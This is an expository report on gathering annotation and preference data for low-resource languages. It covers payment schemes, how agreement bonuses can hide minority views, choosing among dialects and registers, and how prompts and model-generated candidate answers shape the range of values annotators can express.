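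Offering good pay does not ensure that poor people get the work. Karya's chief executive told TIME in 2023 that when Karya opened its app to anyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. Karya then asked local charities to hand out access codes. At that time it also capped each person's earnings at $1,500, after which someone else took their place. The validator's $3,000 suggests that this cap no longer applies to everyone.

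TIME reported that Chandrika, a teacher in Karnataka, received 2,570 rupees ($31.30) for about six hours of reading aloud in Kannada. This was roughly what she kept from a month's teaching after bus fares. She was due a validation bonus of another 50 per cent once someone confirmed that her recordings were accurate. DRK Foundation, one of Karya's funders, describes a stricter arrangement in which workers receive payment for each small task after it passes a quality check.

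Either arrangement suits reading aloud, because a validator can check whether a recording matches its sentence. But if the same worker had to say whether a joke about mothers-in-law was offensive, a validator could only compare her answer with his own or other people's, and a third of her possible earnings would depend on that comparison.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers in poorer countries who suppress their own cultural judgement and guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. The review does not estimate how often this happens. This behaviour is predictable when a client can withhold pay over a matter of opinion, and it would leave few traces in the data.

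Pay per item also rewards speed. An annotator who pauses over a difficult case earns less per hour, so the cases on which people are most likely to differ may get the least thought. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), in which 247 people rated conversations between AI agents, paid a fixed £3, £5 or £8 depending on length, then topped up each submission to at least £12.71 an hour, the UK's National Living Wage. Someone who spent 40 minutes on an £8 conversation would get about 47p extra. With this top-up, careful annotators lose little by taking their time, as long as the project can measure working time fairly.

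### Prize pools, authorship and ownership

Hula speakers fund their translation project themselves. Members who live in towns, and who may use Hula less but have more to spend, give between 10 and 100 kina (Papua New Guinea's currency) to a shared pool. Translators, mostly in the village, receive 0.10 kina per sentence. At that rate, the whole collection of just over 12,000 sentences would cost about 1,212 kina, an average of 16 kina per translator. Olewale and colleagues report that the translators finished a first batch of 2,000 sentences in two weeks and a second of 1,500 in three days.

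The payments are small and the site also has a leaderboard, so it is hard to say how much the money motivates contributors. The arrangement lets people in the towns take part in the project by sending some of their income to the village. It could cause trouble if the project began collecting judgements about norms, because relatives in town would then be paying villagers for opinions the relatives might dislike. A rule that donors have no say over which answers earn money would help.

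Authorship is free to offer and can matter a great deal to a student or junior researcher. *Building Better* recommends agreeing on the rules for authorship before work begins, and telling annotators that they can become co-authors by helping with the design, choosing culturally relevant examples, analysing errors or writing part of the paper. It also recommends proper pay, secured for example by a legally binding contract. Authorship will appeal most to people with academic ambitions, who already supply much of the data for small languages. It also makes contributors' names public, which suits cultural material better than judgements on sensitive subjects. Karya paid the contributors to its collection of regional recipes and credited them by name.

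Contributors who own their data can keep earning from it after the first payment. Under the model TIME described, whenever Karya resold a dataset, all the revenue went to the workers who had made it, in proportion to their hours. This also ties contributors' income to what buyers want. A company buying preference data would care very much about what contributors say, whereas TIME noted that many AI companies buying speech data cared more about the structure of the language.

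### Why paying for agreement hides minority views

Many projects judge quality by whether annotators agree, so they might pay a bonus for agreement to encourage care. Suppose a project pays one unit per item and adds 50 per cent if a label matches the majority of three annotators. One annotator finds a post offensive but expects 70 per cent of other people to disagree.

If she labels it honestly, she is in the majority when at least one of the other two also calls it offensive. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, so she earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 1.255 units on average. If she gives the label she expects from the others, her chance of being in the majority is 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, and she earns 1.455 units on average. Labelling honestly therefore costs her 0.2 units on average, about 14 per cent of what she could have earned.

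The cost grows as she expects to be more isolated:

| Share of others she expects to disagree | Average pay for her honest label | Average pay for the label she expects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| 60% | 1.320 | 1.420 |
| 70% | 1.255 | 1.455 |
| 90% | 1.095 | 1.495 |

Suppose three annotators label each item, and each gets a bonus b for matching the majority. An annotator who expects a share p of the others to disagree with her, where p is more than half, loses b(2p − 1) on average by labelling honestly. Adding annotators, a standard way to make labels more reliable, increases this loss. If base pay is 1, the bonus is 0.5 and p is 70 per cent, an annotator in a group of five earns 1.174 on average by giving her honest label and 1.458 by giving the label she expects from the others. The difference is 0.284, compared with 0.2 in a group of three.

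If everyone who finds the post offensive reasons like this, a community split 70 to 30 over whether it is offensive will produce unanimous labels. Inter-annotator agreement rises, and the organisers may conclude that quality has improved. Publishing disaggregated labels or using perspectivist annotation won't recover the minority view, because it is missing from the individual labels too.

Annotators in the minority who answer honestly earn less than those in the majority who do the same, though the work is identical, and some of them will presumably leave.

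The calculation assumes that annotators care about the bonus and have some idea of what others will say. Many will not think about it, and people often overestimate how many others share their views. Both would weaken the effect. Members of a religious minority are less likely to overestimate this, and anyone else who does would soon learn otherwise after missing several bonuses.

### Experiments on incentives and honesty

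Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, tested different ways of describing a bonus on a task with a strong subjective element. They asked 1,135 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name the main emotion in each of ten tweets. Each worker received $0.50 and could earn a $0.10 bonus. They randomly varied what workers were told would earn the bonus: extra effort, accuracy in the eyes of experts, approval by professors, agreement with other workers, or one of two more elaborate kinds of agreement.

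The wording made no significant difference on easy tweets. On difficult ones, such as sarcastic tweets, workers agreed most when the bonus was for answers that matched other people's and were "at the same time novel". They agreed least when the researchers asked only for extra effort. Asking only for agreement with other workers did not significantly outperform the appeal to effort. A ten-cent bonus on a single short task evidently did not lead workers to favour the expected answer.

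That is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment could not detect this harm. It scored workers by how often they agreed with one another and derived the "correct" emotions from the most popular labels. Workers could have scored higher either by reading more carefully or by guessing what others would say.

The "novel" wording is a plain-English version of the peer truth serum, a scheme that pays more for matching others on an answer that is more common than people had predicted. In a simple version, the project divides the payment for a match by the share of people expected to give that answer. Suppose people generally expect 20 per cent to find the post offensive, but our annotator expects 30 per cent, partly because of her own reaction. Calling it offensive then pays her 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 on average, while calling it harmless pays 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, so she earns more by answering honestly. If she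 also expects 20 per cent, both labels pay 1 on average, and honesty makes no difference to her pay.

This improves on paying for plain agreement, but it requires a decent estimate of what people expect, which a project with 15 annotators will struggle to get. Madjiheurem and colleagues tested ordinary wording because few contributors would understand the formula.

Another approach is to tell people that honest answers will earn them more money. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) describes an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers reviewed three short texts for grammar, clarity and relevance. The instructions said researchers had formally shown that giving an honest personal opinion was the best way to maximise the bonus. Two texts were extracts from poems with misspellings added, and the third consisted of random words. These texts can show whether reviewers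 read carefully, but few people are likely to hold an unpopular opinion about the clarity of random words, so the experiment tests effort better than it tests willingness to report views that one's neighbours don't share.

Before choosing how to pay, a project could directly test whether an agreement bonus suppresses minority views, using a few dozen contested items. It would first ask annotators for their private views on these items, with no money at stake. It would then randomly assign them a flat fee or an agreement bonus and have them label the same items among many others. If the bonus suppresses minority views, annotators offered it would switch to the popular label more often than those paid a flat fee.

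### Paying for care without paying for conformity

The simplest alternative is to pay bonuses only on items with a clear answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that can check only a sample of an annotator's work and pays a bonus if the sample passes a statistical test. The analysis implies that the checked items should have highly certain answers and look like all the others, so that annotators can't save their effort for the test. In experiments with preference data, such items revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell the reader to pick a particular option. In a Hausa project, a suitable item might pair a good answer with one that switches to another language halfway through.

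*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested annotators' understanding before a subjective labelling task, using four quotations on which earlier annotators had almost completely agreed. Organisers of a community project using such a test would need to ask who those earlier annotators were. If they were all urban graduates, their agreement might reflect a shared norm, and the test would screen out villagers who don't share it. Questions about grammar or plain fact are safer, but speakers from different groups should check those too.

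Projects can also pay for explanations. An annotator gets the extra money for giving a relevant reason, whichever label she chooses, so she loses no money by taking a minority view. Munir and colleagues point to work that uses written reasons to separate real agreement from careless labelling. Carelessness is already hard to tell from real disagreement, though, and payment makes it harder. A chatbot can now produce a plausible reason in seconds. Written explanations also favour people who write easily, so accepting spoken ones would help those who are more comfortable talking. Whoever approves the reasons should check only that they address the item, because a reviewer who pays for "good" reasons will soon favour the ones they agree with.

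### Fair pay and volunteer motivation

Munir and colleagues report that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on data that requires special knowledge, because they care about the subject and aren't rushing to earn the next payment. Cieri describes a project that improved its interface instead of raising its pay rates, and got better data without attracting people interested only in the money. However, Kalika Bali, a linguist at Microsoft Research, told TIME that data from Karya typically had an error rate below 1 per cent, which she partly credited to its high wages. Bali is an unpaid member of Karya's oversight board, and her figure doesn't come from a comparison of the same task at different pay rates.

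This evidence concerns accuracy on tasks with a right answer, so it reveals very little about which reward produces more sincere judgements about respect or offence. The stronger argument for pay is that it changes who can afford to take part. The sums need not be large, and a company that will profit from the data has little excuse for offering T-shirts instead. If 15 annotators each judged 1,000 pairs of candidate answers at two minutes a pair, the work would take 500 hours. Wages would total $2,500 at Karya's basic rate, or $5,000 at its rate for advanced tasks.

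Volunteering is fair, however, when a community works on its own language for its own purposes, as long as everyone knows the terms at the start and the community keeps control of the result. Its members have their own reasons to take part, and wages on that scale would far exceed the Hula prize pool.

If a project has money for contributors, the safest way to pay for judgements about norms is by time, at the same rate whatever the answer, with any bonuses limited to items that have clear answers. Contributors who don't want the money can give it to a shared fund. Leaderboards do less harm in translation or recording than in preference tasks, where a public ranking by peer approval works much like a bonus for agreement. Projects should publish their payment rules with the data, since 95 per cent agreement means much less if annotators earned a bonus for agreeing.

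## Choosing which dialects and registers to collect

A dialect is the form of a language used in one region or social group. A register is the form used for one kind of occasion, such as a sermon, a news report or a chat with a cousin. Most projects choose among these varieties without discussing it. A menu lists "Bengali" or "Igbo", the guidelines require correct spelling, and the data comes from people who can work within those limits.

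### How one variety comes to stand for a language

Large platforms usually give each language a single code, which can hide variation within it. Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *VAANI* that India's 2011 census identified 1,369 mother tongues and grouped those with more than 10,000 speakers into 121 languages.

Common Voice, Mozilla's platform for volunteer speech recordings, allows one code and one spelling system per language. *Speech Technologies Datasets for African Under-Served Languages* (Ngue Um, Tyers Morton and colleagues, 2025) describes a camp in Cameroon in September 2024 that prepared 31 African languages for the platform. The organisers wanted two people per language, ideally speaking different dialects. The two Tupuri speakers brought sentences in slightly different spellings, one from the border with Chad and the other from around Kaele in Cameroon. Tupuri speakers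 did not seem to be arguing over the spelling, but the platform allowed only one entry for the language, so the organisers made the pair pool their sentences.

Rules about spelling also affect who can take part. The camp accepted only languages with a standard spelling and some literature, and its contributors had to read sentences aloud. Most schools in Africa teach in the former colonial language, so many fluent speakers of an African language cannot read it.

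A project devoted to a neglected dialect can still favour one variety of that dialect. *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts models to Québec French using news, social media and forums. According to the paper, this text favours urban, younger people who are active online, and under-represents rural, older, Indigenous and immigrant speakers. Organisers may also prefer educated contributors because they expect better work from them. Abraham, Goel and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers*, using 109 hours of Marathi speech from 36 people. They found that low-income workers produced data of comparable quality to that of university students.

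Reviewers narrow the range further when they treat regional speech as a mistake, and software can do the same. Project Vaani, which records speech across India, flags transcripts that a language model rates as improbable. A model trained mostly on standard text will tend to rate dialect as improbable, so the check may flag the speech the project wants. Vaani has a sensible safeguard, which is to send flagged files to people from the same district. Another project might send them to someone who changes the dialect to standard language. *Volunteering in North-East India for open speech data*, a personal account of collecting speech for Vaani, makes a similar point about borrowed words. A community whose houses had no windows will borrow a word for "window", and a reviewer who objects is applying a literary standard to conversation.

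The source text also affects the register. Singh and colleagues note that news is the easiest text to find online in many African languages, so datasets lean towards its grammar and vocabulary. For some languages at the Cameroon camp, the Bible was the main source available. The organisers had banned it, but several teams submitted it anyway, and some dropped out when asked for something else. Neither news nor the Bible has many examples of how people tease a friend or turn down more food from a mother-in-law.

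A standard dialect can also reflect an old social ranking. According to *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2025), the western dialect of influential upper-caste Hindu landlords became the usual written form when printing reached Bengal. People came to associate eastern speech with farmers, refugees, Muslims and lower-caste Hindus. A reviewer who "corrects" eastern Bengali may therefore be reinforcing that ranking.

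### Dialect and register in Aya

Only about 200 Aya users, or 6.6 per cent, named a dialect. Malay is among the largest Southeast Asian languages in the dataset, but it has no contributions in the regional dialects that many people speak in some Malaysian states. Singh and colleagues warn that the French examples may focus on the history, food and songs of France and include little about Québec, Togo or Senegal.

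The project kept languages separate to make the data easier to classify and reuse. This excluded code-switching, the common habit of moving between languages or dialects within a conversation. Someone who scolds in one language and jokes in another had to record the two languages separately.

Many languages also force a writer to choose a level of formality. In Yoruba, for instance, a pronoun that roughly means "they" can also refer respectfully to one person. Aya left such choices to individual annotators. It instructed them to follow the norms of their own speech community and, if in doubt, to imagine the voice they would expect from a language model.

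Leaving the choice to speakers avoided imposing one rule from outside. But the data does not show whose rule each answer follows, and in a language with five contributors, a model may learn what counts as polite from only five people. The advice for doubtful cases is also a problem because it relies on annotators' idea of how a chatbot talks. They probably get that idea from existing chatbots, which were trained largely on English.

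### Accuracy for speakers of other varieties

If one variety dominates the data, a model may misunderstand people who speak another, and may also answer them according to the dominant group's norms. The evidence for misunderstanding is much stronger, although most of it comes from speech recognition and translation.

For *Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects*, Dipto, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected 78 hours of Bengali from 394 speakers in ten regions of Bangladesh. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The best model trained only on standard Bengali had an average rate of 0.81. Further training on the regional recordings reduced this to 0.70. The rate fell from 0.49 to 0.36 in Tangail, but only from 0.93 to 0.85 in Chittagong.

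They also checked by hand about 50 distinctively regional words from each region. The standard-trained model got 1 to 9 per cent of them right, and often substituted a standard word that sounded similar. Regional training raised this to 16 to 53 per cent. If a project lets people dictate their answers, software could therefore standardise a contributor's wording before any reviewer sees it.

Differences within a smaller area are more modest. In *A study on the impact of region specific data*, Basu, Pavan K J and colleagues (2026) trained 50 speech models, each on recordings from a single Indian district. They compared each model's error rate for its own district with its error rates for other districts where people speak the same language.

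| Language | Whisper, same district | Whisper, other districts | Wav2Vec2, same district | Wav2Vec2, other districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maithili | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Kannada | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Bengali | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Hindi | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Errors rose in every row. Distance correlated only weakly with the size of the increase (about 0.2 for Whisper and 0.3 for Wav2Vec2), accounting for less than a tenth of the variation. All the Bengali districts were in the Indian state of West Bengal, which may be why the Bengali gap looks so small compared with the results from Bangladesh.

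Written translation shows a similar pattern. *Dialect Matters* (2026) trained a model to translate between English and Igala, a Nigerian language, using 444 sentences in the Idah dialect. On BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference version, the model reached 13.2 for Idah, 11.5 for Ankpa, 9.1 for Ogugu and 8.5 for Ibaji. All four scores are poor, and the gaps between them are only rough estimates because there is so little data.

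The models in these studies are small, and the strongest current models would presumably make fewer mistakes. But the same problem has appeared in several languages and two kinds of task, so a project should expect it until its own tests show otherwise.

### Whether the dominant group's norms come too

Researchers have tested this claim far less. The closest to a direct test is a study by Das and colleagues, who combined 19 datasets with two base models to train 38 Bengali sentiment models, which score how positive a text is. They gave the models pairs of sentences that differed only in the identity mentioned or in wording typical of one group.

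In one pair of sentences, both described water as an important element of the environment, but one used *pani*, the usual word among Bangladeshis, and the other used *jol*, the usual word among Indian Bengalis. One model scored the *pani* sentence at 0.98, which is very positive, and the *jol* sentence at 0.11. Of the 38 models, 19 favoured Bangladeshi identities or wording, ten favoured Indian ones and nine showed no consistent preference. A project that screened its data with such a model could discard an answer because of which side of the border its author came from.

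The western dialect's historical prestige evidently did not ensure that models would favour it. Das and colleagues found no significant link between dataset developers' backgrounds and the direction of bias. Their test could easily have missed one, since developers of only 12 datasets replied and most who gave their backgrounds were Bangladeshi, with few Indians. The base model also affected the direction of bias, as one dataset produced a preference for Indian identities with a multilingual base model and for Bangladeshi ones with a model built for Bengali.

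These results show that models can attach different values to different dialects, but not that a model learns one region's views on a topic such as obedience to parents.

In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three annotators for each Arabic dialect marked online comments as sexist or not. A majority marked 34.5 per cent of the Egyptian comments as sexist and 49.2 per cent of the Moroccan ones. Moroccan annotators may object more readily, or the Moroccan comments may have been worse, since each group read different comments. The share marked as sexist also varied by 22.1 percentage points among the Moroccan annotators, more than the 14.7-point gap between the two dialects. Replacing one Moroccan annotator might therefore change the labels about as much as switching dialects.

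Standard Igbo is closely linked to Imo State, while the dialect of Ebonyi State is under-represented. When Uzor and colleagues told models to answer their multiple-choice questions as people from one state or the other, accuracy differed by only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. This small difference is weak reassurance, as they acknowledge, because every question had the same correct answer for both states. They also changed or removed questions on which native speakers could not agree. This is reasonable for a test of shared knowledge, but it removes the customs most likely to vary by region.

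Whether a word is harmful can depend on the region where it is used. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of labelled posts in 15 African languages, gives the example of the Hausa word *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. If three northern annotators read a southern post that uses it as an insult, they may all mark the post as harmless, and a classifier trained on their labels would then fail to flag it. A classifier trained on southern labels might flag friendly greetings between northerners. Annotators in either group could agree with each other perfectly, so inter-annotator agreement would not reveal the problem. Annotators therefore need to know where a post comes from, and the classifier needs that information as an input.

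None of these studies trained models on preferences from different regions and compared the models' answers. A project could do this with two regions and one set of candidate answers, each written in both dialects. People from both regions would judge every version, and the project would train one model on each region's judgements. If the two models' answers reflected different norms even when the wording was the same, the main concern would be whom the project recruits. If the norms in a model's answers changed with the dialect of the question, the project would also need to examine the language it collected.

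### Sampling by district

Project Vaani, led by the Indian Institute of Science and Google, selects speakers by district instead of working from a list of languages. It has covered 165 of India's roughly 800 districts and collected about 200 hours of speech in most of them. Each district needs at least 800 speakers, with a balance of women and men and an even spread of ages from 20 to 70. Nobody may supply more than 15 minutes, so a district with 200 hours of speech has an effective number of contributors of at least 800.

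Speakers look at photographs, some of them taken in their own district, and say whatever comes to mind in the language or dialect they use at home. This lets people who cannot read take part, and it works for languages without a script. By 2026 the project had recorded 158,441 speakers and 105 languages, including many that the organisers might never have listed.

The method is expensive, mainly because of transcription. Dipto and colleagues paid 300 Bangladeshi taka for each hour of speech collected and 2,000 taka for each hour transcribed. At those rates, 200 hours from one district would cost 60,000 taka to record and 400,000 to transcribe in full. Pulikodan and colleagues transcribed only 5 to 10 per cent of the audio in most districts to limit the cost. Fieldwork adds to the expense. The volunteer in North-East India travelled more than 4,000 kilometres by road, often to places with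 little or no internet access, and thought such a diverse region needed more time and closer local partnerships.

District sampling doesn't guarantee equal coverage either. Most of Vaani's data is in a few major languages. Speakers also had to be natives of their area and prove where they lived with identity documents. These rules keep the link between speech and place clear, but they leave out migrants, who may mix varieties more than anyone.

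A project that collects judgements could manage with far fewer people per district. If 70 per cent of a district prefers one answer, a random sample of 800 will usually come within about 3 percentage points of that figure, and a sample of 100 within about 9. For most purposes, 100 people in each of eight districts would be more useful than 800 in one.

### Tags, matched reviewers and several spellings

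Tagging each item with its dialect is much cheaper. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) reports too little Mfantse in its Fante data, too little Anlo in its Ewe data, and few rural forms of Ga and Kusaal. But it has no dialect tags, so nobody can easily measure the shortfall or test whether a model fails those speakers. *TutlAit v1* (2026), a volunteer collection of Moroccan Tamazight speech, has dialect tags, which show that about two-thirds of the recorded time is in the Atlas variety and just three minutes are in the Rif variety.

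TutlAit's speakers chose their own tags, and no linguist checked them. Someone also has to decide which tags to offer, and linguistic similarity may not be a sufficient guide. *Oral to Web* (2026), which documents minority languages of Bangladesh, separates Telugu and Madrasi, which are linguistically the same language but belong to different communities. It is safer to let people name their own variety and compare their answers with where they have lived. Vaani stores a postal code, the languages each speaker knows and how long they have lived in the area.

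Matching reviewers to contributors is harder. Vaani's transcribers must come from the district where the speech was recorded, a rule that *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) also describes for its Hindi test data. Some evidence suggests that matching matters for judgements too. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) analyses 15 datasets whose organisers randomly assigned items to speakers of different dialects. How far a sentence departed from standard Arabic helped predict whether annotators agreed on its label, as one would expect if people struggle with dialects they don't speak.

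To deal with this, the Arabic sexism project kept a comment only if at least two of its three annotators confirmed that it was in the target dialect, which removed 739 comments, about a tenth of the total. The check protects against confused labels, but it may also remove mixed or borderline speech. In a small language, matching reviewers to dialects can leave only one reviewer per dialect, with nobody to question their judgement. Such projects should probably use matched reviewers to judge meaning and speakers of several varieties to judge norms.

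Accepting several spellings adds no work for contributors, but it does for developers. A model may treat two spellings of a word as two words and learn less about each. The usual remedy is to store the original and add a copy in one standard spelling, which requires someone who knows both spelling systems. Common Voice would also have to change its software, since it has only one place to put Tupuri.

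### The case for a shared standard

Speakers may want a standard form of their language. Basque scholars based their standard on the central dialects, which had the most literary prestige and which all Basque speakers could understand. According to *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (2026), efforts to preserve the other dialects grew alongside the standard, and speakers in the west developed their own written standard. An outside project that insisted on dialect spelling could undermine a choice a community had spent decades making. At the Cameroon camp, the organisers decided they had no right to pick a spelling and left the choice to the language teams, with priority for the most widely used spelling. That was probably the fairest option, though a team of two is a small group to represent all of a language's speakers.

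Another argument for a single standard is that dividing a small dataset weakens every part of it. *Voices Unheard* (2024) found that translation was much worse after training on each Yorùbá dialect alone than after training on all of them together. This is a good reason not to build a separate model for each dialect, but not a reason to leave dialects out, since the better model had learned from all of them. In Igala, a model trained on 899 sentences balanced across dialects scored 11.7 overall, against an average of 10.6 for the Idah model on the four dialects. But the balanced model also had twice as much data, so its higher score may not be due to the mix of dialects.

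Projects that collect alignment data can write most prompts and answers in the standard form of the language, while recruiting annotators from every region and tagging each judgement with the annotator's background. This keeps the data in one pool without hiding regional preferences. It works less well for people who are uncomfortable with the standard form, and some norms will be lost when the wording changes. Greetings, insults and forms of address need examples in each variety, because a southern insult may no longer offend southerners once it is rewritten in the standard form.

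## Writing the prompts, the answers and the guidelines

Organisers usually choose the prompts, a model writes the candidate answers, and the project's guidelines set out what annotators should look for. This preparation can determine much of the result before annotators judge any answers.

### Translated and local prompts

Aya's organisers machine-translated examples from 19 existing datasets and put about a million translated pairs of prompts and answers on the site for contributors to correct. They also wanted the examples to show newcomers what instruction data looks like.

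Singh and colleagues count 7,757 corrected translations in the released dataset, against 138,844 pairs that contributors wrote from scratch, though the release omits translations that contributors left almost unchanged. Reviewers also gave the original pairs the highest average approval rate, about 81 per cent.

Translation can make a prompt meaningless. One English question asks which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary". The translation model turned the options into the Spanish words for "discouraged" and "tired". An editor can use the fish's Spanish name instead, but this removes the trick, because that name doesn't look like a word for a mood.

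Contributors can change a prompt's wording more easily than its subject. Someone translating an English question about splitting a restaurant bill can put it into idiomatic Hausa, but is unlikely to replace it with one about who should pay for a cousin's wedding. Aya's translated test set avoids local subjects. The organisers took 500 prompts from Dolly, a dataset written by employees of the software company Databricks, and removed those that relied on local knowledge, such as why Americans call their game football. They kept 200, including "Is art useless?", and translated them into 101 languages. This is a sensible way to test fluency, but a model could do well on all 200 and still give poor advice about local customs, such as how to hold a funeral.

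Translation is probably good enough for most general instructions, since the *Pak3H* annotators found few of them unsuitable for Pakistan. But prompts about harm, family or religion need local writers. Peter and Devlin describe a project that paid native speakers of eight languages to write 900 harmful prompts and asked them to point out local forms of harm. The project published little about the writers beyond their language, so users of the data can't tell whose idea of harm the prompts reflect.

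A model can also write the prompts. Zhang and colleagues used a Llama model to write 1,146 English prompts for Community Alignment, a preference dataset led by researchers at Meta, and professional translators put them into four other languages. The model's instructions ruled out politics, health, hate speech and human rights, so the shared prompts avoid many of the subjects people disagree about most. Annotators then wrote their own prompts about something that mattered to them, such as religion or family. This brought the missing subjects back, but each person then judged different answers, which makes disagreement hard to measure. A small project could first collect prompts from its contributors and then give everyone the same selection.

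### What people preferred and what models offered

Before collecting that dataset, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models' usual answers cover the range of what people want. They used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs:

- The traditional end of one scale stresses religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. The secular-rational end stresses reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change.
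- The survival end of the other scale stresses economic and physical security, and goes with low trust in outsiders. The self-expression end stresses tolerance, equality, the environment and a say in decisions.

The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or help talking to one's mother. Each came with four short answers from Llama 3.3. One was the model's default, and the researchers picked the other three by hand to represent the two ends of a scale and a balanced position. About 70 per cent of the prompts used one of the two scales above. For the rest, the answers varied in their views on gender roles or on the individual and the group.

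The survey company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries, and each person chose their favourite answers to 20 of the prompts. A secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. People's average scores clustered around the middle, though many fell towards each corner.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o, another language model, compare each reply with the balanced answer. GPT-4o's judgements agreed with the researchers' labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time. In English, nearly every model scored towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two scales. The researchers took the models' lowest score on each scale and found that 41 per cent of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59 per cent were more traditional, or more concerned with security,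 than any of the models.

The 41 per cent figure leaves out every occasion on which someone chose the default answer. People chose it 61 per cent of the time in the United States, 45 per cent in Brazil and 35 per cent in India, whereas random choice among the four answers would give 25 per cent. Americans evidently liked the default a good deal, so the figure overstates how badly it suited them. The case against the default is stronger in India, where the rate was closer to chance.

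Individual scores also rest on very few choices. If the two scales had equal numbers of prompts, each person saw about seven per scale. Removing the default choices leaves around three per scale for a typical American and four or five for a typical Indian. Someone with no settled leaning could end up well away from the middle by chance. This would make people's values look more varied than they are, but it can't explain why the average person was near the middle and the models were not.

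### How to get different answers from a model

Most projects generate candidate answers by running the same prompt several times with some randomness in word choice. Zhang and colleagues checked sets of four answers made this way. Averaged across the models, only 15 per cent of sets contained a traditional answer and 30 per cent a survival-oriented one. More randomness didn't reliably produce more of these answers, because it mostly changed the wording.

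They then had a single model write all four answers at once, instructing it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". Although the instruction named neither value, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53 per cent. The researchers call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely. The models could evidently write traditional answers, but rarely did so by default.

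To see whether this matters for training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and prepared three sets of candidate answers. One set came from a single Llama model run repeatedly, one from 21 different models, and one from a single Llama model asked for answers reflecting diverse values. GPT-4o simulated an annotator with perfectly consistent tastes, for example one who always prefers the more traditional answer. The researchers trained models on GPT-4o's choices, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the original model's. If it preferred the trained models' answers 50 per cent of the time, training had made no difference.

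The table gives results for the smaller of two Llama models after supervised training on the chosen answers, followed by direct preference optimisation.

| Value the judge preferred | One model, run repeatedly | 21 models | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

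Training on repeated answers from one model taught almost nothing about traditional values. If all four answers are secular, the most traditional of them is barely traditional, and a model learns little from being trained to prefer it. Adding answers from 20 more models helped much less than changing the instruction. The pattern was similar for the larger model and for other training methods, but when the researchers showed the smaller model ten examples of survival-oriented choices instead of training it, the answers from 21 models worked better.

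The same judge chose the training answers and marked the results, so the experiment shows whether a model can learn the judge's preferences from a given set of answers, even if the judge's idea of "traditional" differs from a person's. Zhang and colleagues consider the failure of ordinary sampling a stronger finding than the success of their own method, which they tested on only two scales.

The language of the prompt also affected the answers. Models answering in French, Italian or Portuguese mostly stayed in the same corner as in English, but in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival-oriented answers. When a small Llama model wrote an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, the English version praised inclusivity and civic engagement, while the Hindi version emphasised free access, neutrality and saving time. Answers generated in English and then translated may therefore offer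 annotators a different range of values from answers generated in the local language. Indian participants' scores also centred on the middle, so the shift doesn't mean that the Hindi answers suited Hindi speakers better.

### Applying this to a small language

None of the five national samples represents a small language community. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, and half of the Indian participants took the survey in English. The later Community Alignment dataset resembles a village project even less, because its annotators needed some English to follow the instructions and explain their choices, and about 82 per cent of those in India had completed post-secondary education.

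The claim that the same problem affects a language like Hula or Igala is therefore an inference. The mechanism should carry over, because people in any language can choose only from what they are offered. But the gap could be quite different in size, and the models in the study, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are old. A project should run its own check by generating answers to a few dozen prompts and asking several speakers which positions are missing.

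In a small language, a model's answers may also differ in fluency, a problem that the study's professional translators largely avoided. If the secular answer is fluent and the religious one is clumsy, annotators may choose the secular answer for its grammar, and the reward model will learn a preference for secular comfort. A speaker of the language should correct all the answers before anyone compares them. Annotators also need a way to reject every answer and write their own. Zhang and colleagues allowed this in an early exploratory study with about 200 people per country, which helped them decide which values to test.

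Organisers shouldn't assume that speakers of a low-resource language want traditional answers. Inglehart and Welzel's scales separate countries well on questions about God, abortion and national pride, but they did not separate the five countries on everyday prompts, where nearly all the variation was within countries. The most important disagreement in a community may also be about something else, such as how much a person with a salary owes to relatives.

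### Preferences written from survey answers

Another way to get varied data is to start from existing survey responses. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses the Integrated Values Survey, which contains interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. The first *PLURAL* release covers 100 people from each of 20 countries, matched to the national population by sex, age and education.

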